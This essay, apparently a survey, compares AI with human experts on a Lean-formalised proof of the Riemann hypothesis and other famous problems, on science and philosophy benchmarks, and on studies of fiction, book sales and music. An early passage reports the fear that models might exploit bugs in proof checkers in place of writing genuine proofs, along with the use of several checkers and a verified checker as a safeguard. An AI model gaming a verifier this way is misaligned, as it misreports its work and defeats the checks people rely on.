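Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker, con-leche, went through 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes.

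Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Such bugs became a more pressing worry during 2026, as con-leche's creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). AI models had become very good at finding them, and some people feared that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has never seen a model try this unless someone told it to. Con-leche also comes with a proof, starting from set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

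So we know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone knows why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Alberto Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. By his own account it still has problems, but if he can fix them, his proof may be more useful to people.

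### Three more open problems

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns waves that converge on a small region. The conjecture holds that extreme focusing can last only very briefly, so the waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one, as 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation, and formalized it in Lean the next day.

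The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture. A needle can turn through every direction within a region of very small area. The conjecture says that a set containing a needle in every direction must still have full dimension, however small its volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is a basic operation in computing, and the open question was how quickly the number of steps must grow with the size of the matrices. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many experts expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, and in November it published a 111-page proof that no method can do better (described in Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication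 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 gives roughly a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the school method. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be so large that a theoretically faster method is useless in practice.

The invariant subspace problem had misled several experts. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space and preserves addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator sends at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting used in quantum mechanics, similarly sends some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the single point zero.

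According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a positive solution to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert space in 2013. A gap turned up within days, and they withdrew the paper. Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, also announced a positive solution for Hilbert space in 2023.

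The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such part. An internal research model had found it on 14 November by building ever larger finite blocks, coupling copies of the same block through small disturbances, and taking the limit. Nine days earlier Claude had read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, so one company's AI built on the work of another's. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped with the wording.

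The Lean version differs slightly from the paper, for instance in how it takes the limit, and only a human reader can confirm that a Lean statement means what its authors intended. Go Check Yourself read the statement for *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and found that it does concern Hilbert space. The site also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers. As a control, it deleted the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and the proof stopped working, as it should.

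### Whether AI has passed the best mathematicians

The companies choose which results to publish, so a list of successes is little guide to how often their models fail. AI might also have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues convincingly that this doubt is reasonable for the earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. The 706 results of October also make luck an unlikely explanation.

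The leading companies' internal models have passed the best mathematicians at proving theorems that somebody has already stated. AI still can't prove everything. In late November it had not solved the "mass gap", the second half of the Millennium Problem on Yang–Mills theory, but neither had any person, and people had been trying for much longer. It is unclear from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis how much a good human partner still adds.

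Several mathematicians complain that these results hide how much human work went into them. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's models produced one in October. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

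Other results drew similar complaints. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo regretted that someone had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to discover that they used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge announced progress on Navier–Stokes, based on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, hours before OpenAI did. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) insists that nobody should forget Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

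The complaints are fair, and they count against the claim that AI did this mathematics from scratch. They matter less when judging whether AI or humans are better at proving theorems, because every human expert could use the earlier work too. Mathematicians have always built on one another's results, but they are expected to credit the people whose work they use.

### What mathematics is besides proof

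Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that technique is only part of mathematics. Following the mathematician William Thurston, they write that a good proof also explains, by showing readers which steps matter most, which are new and which are routine, and therefore what else the method might solve. Such a proof is also easier to repair. A single wrong sign can break a long calculation, but someone can usually fix it if the strategy is clear.

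Experienced mathematicians rely on this sense of a proof's strategy, which Klowden and Tao call its "smell", to decide whether an argument is worth checking. AI makes the smell less reliable because a model can write something that looks exactly like good mathematics but contains an absurd mistake. Lean catches such mistakes, but it accepts any correct proof, whether illuminating or incomprehensible. Klowden and Tao expected that more and more theorems would be proved without being understood, and the seventeen million lines of Lean are a clear example.

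Another comes from the matrix multiplication paper. On the way to its main result, OpenAI's model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of steps per item. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the first result of its kind for Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that theorists use to measure difficulty, and that researchers had wanted one since the 1970s. It also reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that OpenAI had not formalised the step to general circuits in Lean, and supplied it. If Faisal's account is right, the model could prove an important theorem without anyone, possibly including the model, recognising its importance.

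For now, people do much of the explaining. Amir Shpilka (2026) wrote an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, and Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of Claude's operator. OpenAI seems to agree that this work is necessary, since it calls its manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One manuscript disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are for computers. OpenAI asked a group of experts to organise the study of the manuscript, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis.

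Explaining may not remain a human speciality. Klowden and Tao warn against defending human thought by listing qualities that machines lack, because the list keeps shrinking, and chess and conversation have already dropped off it. In March 2026 they could still suggest asking whether an AI can explain and defend the thinking behind its proof. They also wrote that a fully autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep conjectures, which was out of date within months. Judging by Claude's five pages on invariant subspaces, their point about explanation may soon be out of date too.

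A stronger defence of human mathematics would hold even if AI were better at all of it. Klowden and Tao lean towards defining mathematics as whatever mathematicians do, and on that view people can value the activity for its own sake, as chess players do. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September 2026, takes a similar position. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *La Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), most of its members are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and it defends mathematics as a human activity and mathematicians' independence from corporate interests. It is harder to say whether anyone will pay mathematicians for this work, which is an urgent question for doctoral students.

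### Science

Much of theoretical physics is calculation, which AI now does extremely well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers were marked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

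Each of these problems was well defined, so a physicist had already done part of the work by deciding that the quantity was worth calculating and turning a vague puzzle into a question with a single answer. The test also didn't require building an apparatus or working out why a measurement looked odd. Current models are still noticeably worse at planning a research project than at calculating.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) tested theory-building in social science, where the questions are less clear-cut. It compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Each had to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with its discussing racial or gender inequality, and offer a theory of why. The study scored the predictions against patterns that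 a statistical analysis had found in a large collection of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is complete disagreement.

| What they had to predict | Average person | Average AI model | 73 people combined | 25 AI models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
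| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

On pairs of features for gender inequality, both people and models did little better than chance.

The average model matched or beat the average person, and its lead was largest on pairs of features, where there were 78 possible combinations. Combining predictions helped people more than models, because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while the models tend to make the same ones. On single features for racial inequality, the combined human prediction was clearly better than the combined AI one, and the human advantage on single features held when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The other differences between the combined predictions could be due to chance.

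Judges who didn't know the source rated the AI's theories as better than the human ones. The AI's theories had more causal paths and hidden variables, but this extra complexity did not make their predictions more accurate, and the human theories predicted more per unit of complexity. The models revised their theories more readily after seeing the results, while people revised selectively, depending on how wrong their predictions had been.

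The human researchers were competent but not the world's best on this subject, since only 17 of the 73 had published on racial or gender inequality. A separate panel of scholars had chosen the variables, so neither side had to decide what to study. The patterns were correlations, which can't show whose causal explanation was correct. The study supports the claim that AI matches individual researchers at one stage of the work in one field.

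### Philosophy

The judges' preference for elaborate theories is a concern for philosophy, where there is usually no data set to test whether an impressive-looking theory is right. Lean is of limited help because philosophers mostly argue about whether to accept the premises, and Lean can show only that a conclusion follows from them.

The LMCA benchmark tests a narrower philosophical skill, judging arguments. It measures the gap between the scores that models and experts give to arguments, so a smaller gap means closer agreement with the experts.

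Experts disagree with one another, so a model can reach parity without matching their scores exactly. A fairer standard is the typical gap between two experts' scores. If two philosophers usually differ by ten points on a hundred-point scale, a model that differs from each of them by ten points would be judging much as an expert does.

However, agreement with experts can't show that AI has surpassed them. If a model noticed a flaw in an argument that every expert had missed, the score it gave the argument would move away from theirs, and its own result would get worse. In *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists could redo the calculation and find that the model had been right. A philosopher who disagrees with a model about an argument can only reread it, and may still disagree.

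Judging arguments is also only part of what philosophers do. They come up with arguments, draw new distinctions and sometimes persuade people that they have been asking the wrong question. A model could match the experts' verdicts on every argument it is given and still be unable to do any of these things.

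## Poetry, fiction and the book market

People write poems and stories for readers, so readers' preferences are much better evidence here than they would be in mathematics. But poems have no equivalent of a proof checker, and readers disagree about books at least as much as philosophers disagree about arguments. The results depend a great deal on which readers judge and which writers the AI is compared with.

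Early experiments mostly used casual readers, who judged AI writing rather differently from trained writers. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people with no expertise in poetry to tell poems by human authors from poems by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports that these readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and thought the AI's poems more beautiful.

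### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used trained writers as both competitors and judges. They recruited 28 people from leading American writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts, the usual final degree in creative writing. These writers produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood or Ernest Hemingway. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, so they did not have to invent the events. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

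In the first part of the experiment, three AI models worked from exactly the same instructions. This is prompting, which means giving a model instructions and examples without changing the model itself. The second part used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen material. It covered 30 living authors from the list:

1. The researchers bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
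2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described what happens in each passage.
3. For each author, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn such descriptions back into the author's own words. They left out the passages that the human writers had to imitate.
4. Each copy then wrote its own version of a passage it had not seen.

Judges compared one human passage with one AI passage without knowing which was which. They saw only those two passages when judging quality, but also saw the original when judging style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from an online panel. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

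The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If *p* is the AI's win rate, the odds of a judge choosing the AI passage are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

OR = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

An odds ratio of 1 means judges chose the AI and the human equally often. An odds ratio of 8.16 means they chose the AI about 2.9 times as often (the square root of 8.16), not eight times, which is a win rate of 74%.

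| AI method | Judges | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI win rate | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompting | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models had only the instructions, the trained writers chose the human passage almost three times in four. General readers were evenly split on style and slightly preferred the AI on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI on both style and quality. The closest result was for quality among the trained writers, where the margin of error put the AI's share at about 52% to 63%.

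Fine-tuning seems to have removed features of AI writing that trained writers disliked. A detection program called Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the higher Pangram scored a passage as AI writing, the less the trained writers liked it. Clichés explained only about a sixth of that link.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons judges gave. General readers tended to praise a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives. General readers also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.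 The 57% win rate among general readers therefore averages over very different tastes.

In interviews afterwards, 21 of the writers discussed choosing the AI's work. Many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI prose from human prose. Some now saw the value of writing more in the process and intention behind it than in the finished text.

This experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Newer models may well do better from instructions alone, so the trained writers' early preference for human work is weak evidence about the models available in December 2026.

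The contest was also somewhat uneven. Each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. Writing programmes also don't mainly teach imitation, since students usually go there to find their own voice. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the second part of the experiment rests on 30 pieces of AI writing. Still, 28 of those 30 had a win rate above 50% for quality, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky imitations.

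The AI beat gifted early-career writers, several of whom have since signed with major publishers. No judge compared an AI's imitation of Atwood with Atwood's own writing.

### Stronger writers and longer works

There seem to be no large blind comparisons between AI and leading authors writing in their own voices. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal contest on his blog between AI and authors he had invited. He did not publish the authors' individual scores, because finishing below the AI might have embarrassed some of them.

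Whether a language model outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. In a study of word association, a team led by Karim Jerbi at the Université de Montréal compared language models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. A program scores each list by the average distance in meaning between its words, so "cat" and "algebra" would score much better than "cat" and "dog". GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants, taken together, scored higher than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still.

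The models in that study are now old, and producing a good list of words is very different from writing a good story. But people's ability probably varies at least as much in fiction as in listing words.

In most newer blind tests of short texts, AI matches human writers or does slightly better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity. Their ratings showed no reliable difference on nine aspects and favoured the AI's stories on authenticity and elaboration. When a language model rated the stories instead, its scores differed from the human scores on all 11 aspects and systematically favoured AI writing. More than 86,000 readers took a blind New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54% of them preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. These readers chose to take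 a quiz about AI, so they aren't a representative sample, but they are probably keener readers than most.

A novelist also has to remember what each character knows, keep several plots moving and withhold information for hundreds of pages. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) presents a model built for writing books and compares it with two general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on seven properties of good narrative. The general models did well at keeping a character's goal active and the point of view steady. Both scored below 8% on keeping a mystery unresolved, while the specialised model reached 32.2%, which suggests that the general models tended to reveal the answer too soon. The test compared AI only with other AI, so even a perfect score would not show that a model matches human novelists. Stronger general models have appeared since.

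AI stories also differ from human ones in their narrative choices. *StoryScope* (2026) took 10,272 story prompts, each with one human story and five by different language models, and described every story by these choices. A program could then tell AI stories from human ones without information about surface style. Fine-tuning a model on an author's sentences may therefore leave its plots recognisable as AI-written. That wouldn't make them worse, since human authors such as Dickens also have recognisable plots.

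Short passages may make AI look better than it is. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), for instance, people who read 8,000-word excerpts still preferred human translations. For original novels, the closest thing to a full-length test is the book market, where customers choose whole books and usually don't know that AI was involved.

### What readers do when they know

The tests so far hid the author from readers. *Bot or not*, by Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues, separated the effect of the text from the effect of what readers were told about its author. In the version published in a journal in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and chose which to say independently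 of who had really written it.

Readers rated the AI's stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated any story higher when they believed a person had written it. As a result, the top ratings went to AI stories that readers took to be human, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports. The preprint of *Bot or not* describes two further experiments with 905 people, in which readers did no better than chance at telling AI stories from human ones. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

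The study used only three human stories, so the AI's lead could reflect which stories the researchers chose. The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because the same story appeared under both labels.

The Czech poetry experiment by Marklová and colleagues shows why it matters that the researchers assigned the labels. They took 16 published poems, cut each at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. They then showed 126 native Czech speakers a mix of the AI's and the poets' stanzas, unlabelled, and asked who had written each one. The readers were right 45.8% of the time. Their knowledge of poetry made no difference, but few of them were experts.

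Readers rated how much they liked each stanza on a scale from 0 to 4, and the AI's stanzas averaged 2.0 while the poets' averaged 1.4. Stanzas that readers believed were written by humans averaged 2.3, and those they believed were written by AI averaged 1.0. This second gap favored humans and was about twice as large as the gap based on who actually wrote the stanzas.

That could be prejudice against AI, but readers might equally have disliked a stanza first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. The Czech paper acknowledges that its experiment can't separate the two explanations. The Villanova readers, by contrast, didn't choose the labels they saw, so their dislike of a text couldn't have determined its label.

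The Czech results also hint at what casual readers like about AI poems. In contemporary verse, readers thought the AI's stanzas made much more sense than the poets', and the AI often rhymed where the poet had not. One free-verse poem by Maria Iljašenko describes two old acquaintances meeting in a museum of jellyfish. The AI continued it in rhyme, in a style the researchers compare to clichéd romantic poetry. Readers saw each stanza on its own, which probably hurt lines that depend on what came before. The researchers used the AI's first attempt, so GPT-4.5 could surely have done better.

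*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) measured the label effect using a well-known writer's work. In *Exercises in Style*, the French author Raymond Queneau retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers paired 30 of these retellings, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4, and asked 556 people which passage in each pair better fitted the intended style.

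Without labels, people chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time. Correct labels reduced this to 47.8%, turning a small lead into a rough tie, while swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. Labels had a much larger effect on 13 AI models that judged the same pairs. They chose the AI's version 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones.

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a long series of experiments in which readers gave lower ratings to poems and stories labelled as AI, whatever the genre, tone or kind of character. But *Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller, preregistered study, found no reliable difference. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.37 for unlabelled stories. Individual ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points, so with roughly 250 readers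 the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The label effect on fiction is probably real and fairly small. Experiments on music and pictures have found similar effects. But the effect was measured in people who were given a text and asked to rate it. Someone deciding which novel to spend ten hours on may care much more about who wrote it, or may only want another book like the last one.

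### What people buy

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers, self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through Pangram and matched the results to daily sales figures from a large publisher. None of the books carried a notice about AI, so the label effect could play little part unless buyers suspected its use.

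| AI text detected in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. The difference was larger among the best-selling 5% of books, only 10% of which had substantial AI text.

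However, these figures cover more than three years, and the AI share grew throughout. Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 and about 20% of copies sold by spring 2026. A few did very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. High output is more common than high sales per book. One author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly published more than 200 romances in a year under 21 names and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book.

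The sales figures don't compare AI with people as cleanly as a blind test does. A person may have devised the plot and characters of a book with 30% AI text and written most of its sentences. The figures also depend on detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that their accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. In the experiment with 50 authors, Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages, which readers liked best. Pangram has improved since then, but some of the most polished AI novels may still be in the "none" row of the table.

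*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers a broader range of books on Amazon, including cookbooks, travel guides and self-help. New e-books rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, when more than half contained AI text. The paper uses the number of customer ratings as a measure of how many people read a book. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than those without, after adjusting for age and category. Their star ratings were also lower, though both gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

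Most of the gap in readership arose because newcomers and authors with few readers adopted AI more than successful authors did. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, those that used AI still had fewer readers, but the gap was only 35% to 40% of its original size. This comparison is a better guide to AI's effect on a book, although authors may use AI for the books they care about least.

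Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. That is a small gain given that the number of new titles tripled, and it came from moderately popular books. In a typical category, the additional titles did not improve the 200 most popular new books each month. If AI were already writing novels that the public preferred to the best human ones, one would expect some improvement there.

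The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI is displacing human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models arrived published more books from 2024 onwards, and that human-written books kept their readers. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that early revenue per book for novels with no AI text fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres.

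Some of the findings that seem to conflict are compatible, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each. The studies also cover different markets. Self-published romance, where fans read quickly and expect familiar plots, is probably much easier to flood with AI books than world history. Reimers and Waldfogel checked only 1,000-word previews for AI text, so they could have missed it in later chapters.

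It is less certain that AI caused the fall in earnings. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group where AI arrived last and spread least. They take this as a sign that the market as a whole was not in decline. But this is only one of eight groups, and fantasy may have prospered for reasons specific to the genre.

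They also report that the number of published books in their sample grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. Much of that difference arises because the sample excludes books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. The fall in early revenue per book is better evidence, because that revenue is measured over the same number of days on sale for each book.

If AI did cause the fall, it did so without writing better books on average, which is the kind of displacement that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Price matters a lot here. In the experiment with 50 authors, fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for a manuscript of that length at the human writers' rates. The $81 does not include turning the raw text into a novel, which may be most of the work.

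### Literary prizes

A novel can sell well without being original. Chakrabarty and colleagues roughly measure a book's originality by how much of it consists of rare phrases that occur in a few older books but nowhere in a huge sample of the internet, with more overlap suggesting less originality. One example from an AI book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the best-selling books with substantial AI text and 37.2% in the best-selling self-published books without any. In 200 books that had won or been up for major literary awards, the figure was 19.1%. Such overlap doesn't prove copying, and a low score doesn't make a book good. But on this measure, popular AI fiction is close to popular self-published human fiction and far from the books that juries admire.

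Prizes could supply the missing comparison with ambitious human writers if more of them openly accepted AI entries. At present, AI tends to come up in publishing as an accusation. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals, or had their books withdrawn by shops, after being accused of using AI. These cases show what publishers fear, but they are poor evidence about the quality of AI writing because the facts are often disputed.

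Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, for very short science fiction, is more useful because its rules allow AI. In 2016 a story written partly by a program passed the first of four rounds of judging, after researchers had supplied the plot and characters. In 2022 a story that the writer Kamome Ashizawa produced with AI won one of the prizes. Ashizawa was competing against people who wrote alone, so the prize is evidence of what a writer can do with AI, but not of how the AI would have done without the writer.

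## Recorded music, pictures and film

A pop song lasts about three minutes, so researchers can play whole songs to listeners in an experiment, which is hardly practical with novels. The best-known song generators, Suno and Udio, turn a written description, with or without lyrics, into a finished recording that includes singing. Researchers have asked whether listeners can tell these songs from human ones and which they prefer. The answers can differ, since a listener may recognize an AI song and still prefer it.

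### Whether listeners can tell

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran in October 2025 for the French streaming service Deezer. Respondents heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and had to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% failed.

O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that one wrong answer out of three was enough to fail the test. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of the respondents passed. People who merely couldn't tell should have done better, so many of them probably made the same mistake. All three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real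 and AI-generated music* (2025). A single misleading track could account for most of the failures. The survey shows that these three tracks fooled nearly everyone, but not how often a typical AI song would. Deezer also licenses software for detecting AI music, so it benefits if people think they can't detect it by ear.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, used a wider range of songs. They collected Suno songs that users had shared on Reddit up to February 2025, and songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. Each listener heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and two came from a set of ten pairs whose songs sounded very alike. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell.

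The researchers used a fifth pair to check whether people were paying attention. It consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song that begins with the announcement that it is not human. The researchers kept the 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and had never heard any of the other songs.

When listeners named one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time on similar pairs and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics, probably because similar songs have fewer irrelevant differences to mislead listeners. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", all of which were wrong. Of the 57% of answers that named one song, 60% were right, so listeners picked out the AI song in about a third of all answers (0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34).

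People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, and so did those who already knew about AI music services. Listeners who commented on the singing or on technical aspects of the sound were also right more often. Musical training may help less when there is no singing. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. Some were composed by AI, some by people, and the rest by both together. The listeners' guesses were only very weakly related to who had actually composed the melodies.

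### Which songs they prefer

The largest preference test is *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 12 music models the same short descriptions, each made of three tags for features such as genre, instrument and mood. More than 2,500 people compared the results with one another and with human recordings that carried the same tags. In about 7,800 of the comparisons, listeners chose the clip they preferred.

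Udio and both versions of Suno beat the human recordings, while the other models did not. The study gives each model a strength score, similar to an Elo rating in chess. If the scores average zero across the 12 models and the human recordings, as such scores usually do, they imply that Suno v3.5 beat the human recordings about 66% of the time and Udio about 52%.

The clips were only ten seconds long and had no vocals. The researchers chose the most energetic ten seconds of each full-length track, so the test couldn't show whether a song developed well or became dull after a minute. All the listeners were between 18 and 34. The human recordings came from Jamendo, a site where independent musicians share their work, so the musicians were neither average people nor the best in the world.

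In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) compared one-minute AI and human pieces meant to convey a particular mood. A wellness company called Myndstream wrote two briefs, one for calming music and one for upbeat music. Its producer composed a piece for each brief. Suno also generated one for each, and the researchers used its first output unchanged. In September 2024, 152 people listened to all four pieces. For each brief, they chose the piece they preferred and the piece that better conveyed the intended mood.

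Overall, 51% of choices favoured the AI's piece and 43% the human one, with the rest undecided. But 59% of choices named the human piece as better at conveying the mood, against 34% for the AI's. About a third of the listeners heard the pieces without labels, and their answers depended heavily on the brief:

| Listeners who saw no labels | Calm pieces | Upbeat pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI's piece | 69% | 39% |
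| Thought the AI's piece conveyed the mood better | 51% | 12% |
| Correctly identified which piece was whose | 14% | 57% |

The study used only one AI piece and one human piece for each mood, so this could mean that Suno was worse at upbeat music, or only that the producer wrote one particularly good upbeat track. Ray Chaudhuri also works for Myndstream, whose producer wrote the human pieces. Still, the gap between liking a piece and thinking that it works matters for music with a practical purpose, such as helping someone relax or accompanying a film scene.

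About 80% of the unlabelled group thought that AI had made the human's calm piece, and nearly everyone who preferred the AI's calm piece believed a human had made it. Correct labels lowered the share who preferred the AI's piece to 41%. Labels had a similar effect on stories and poems.

In a third kind of test, listeners judge which song sounds more realistic. *The authenticity crisis*, by soundmachines, describes a paper in which listeners judged songs from Udio and Producer.ai, another generator, to be more realistic than songs by people. Human recordings are real by definition, so this result mostly reflects what listeners expect a real song to sound like. They may expect exact tuning and clean production, which favours a machine.

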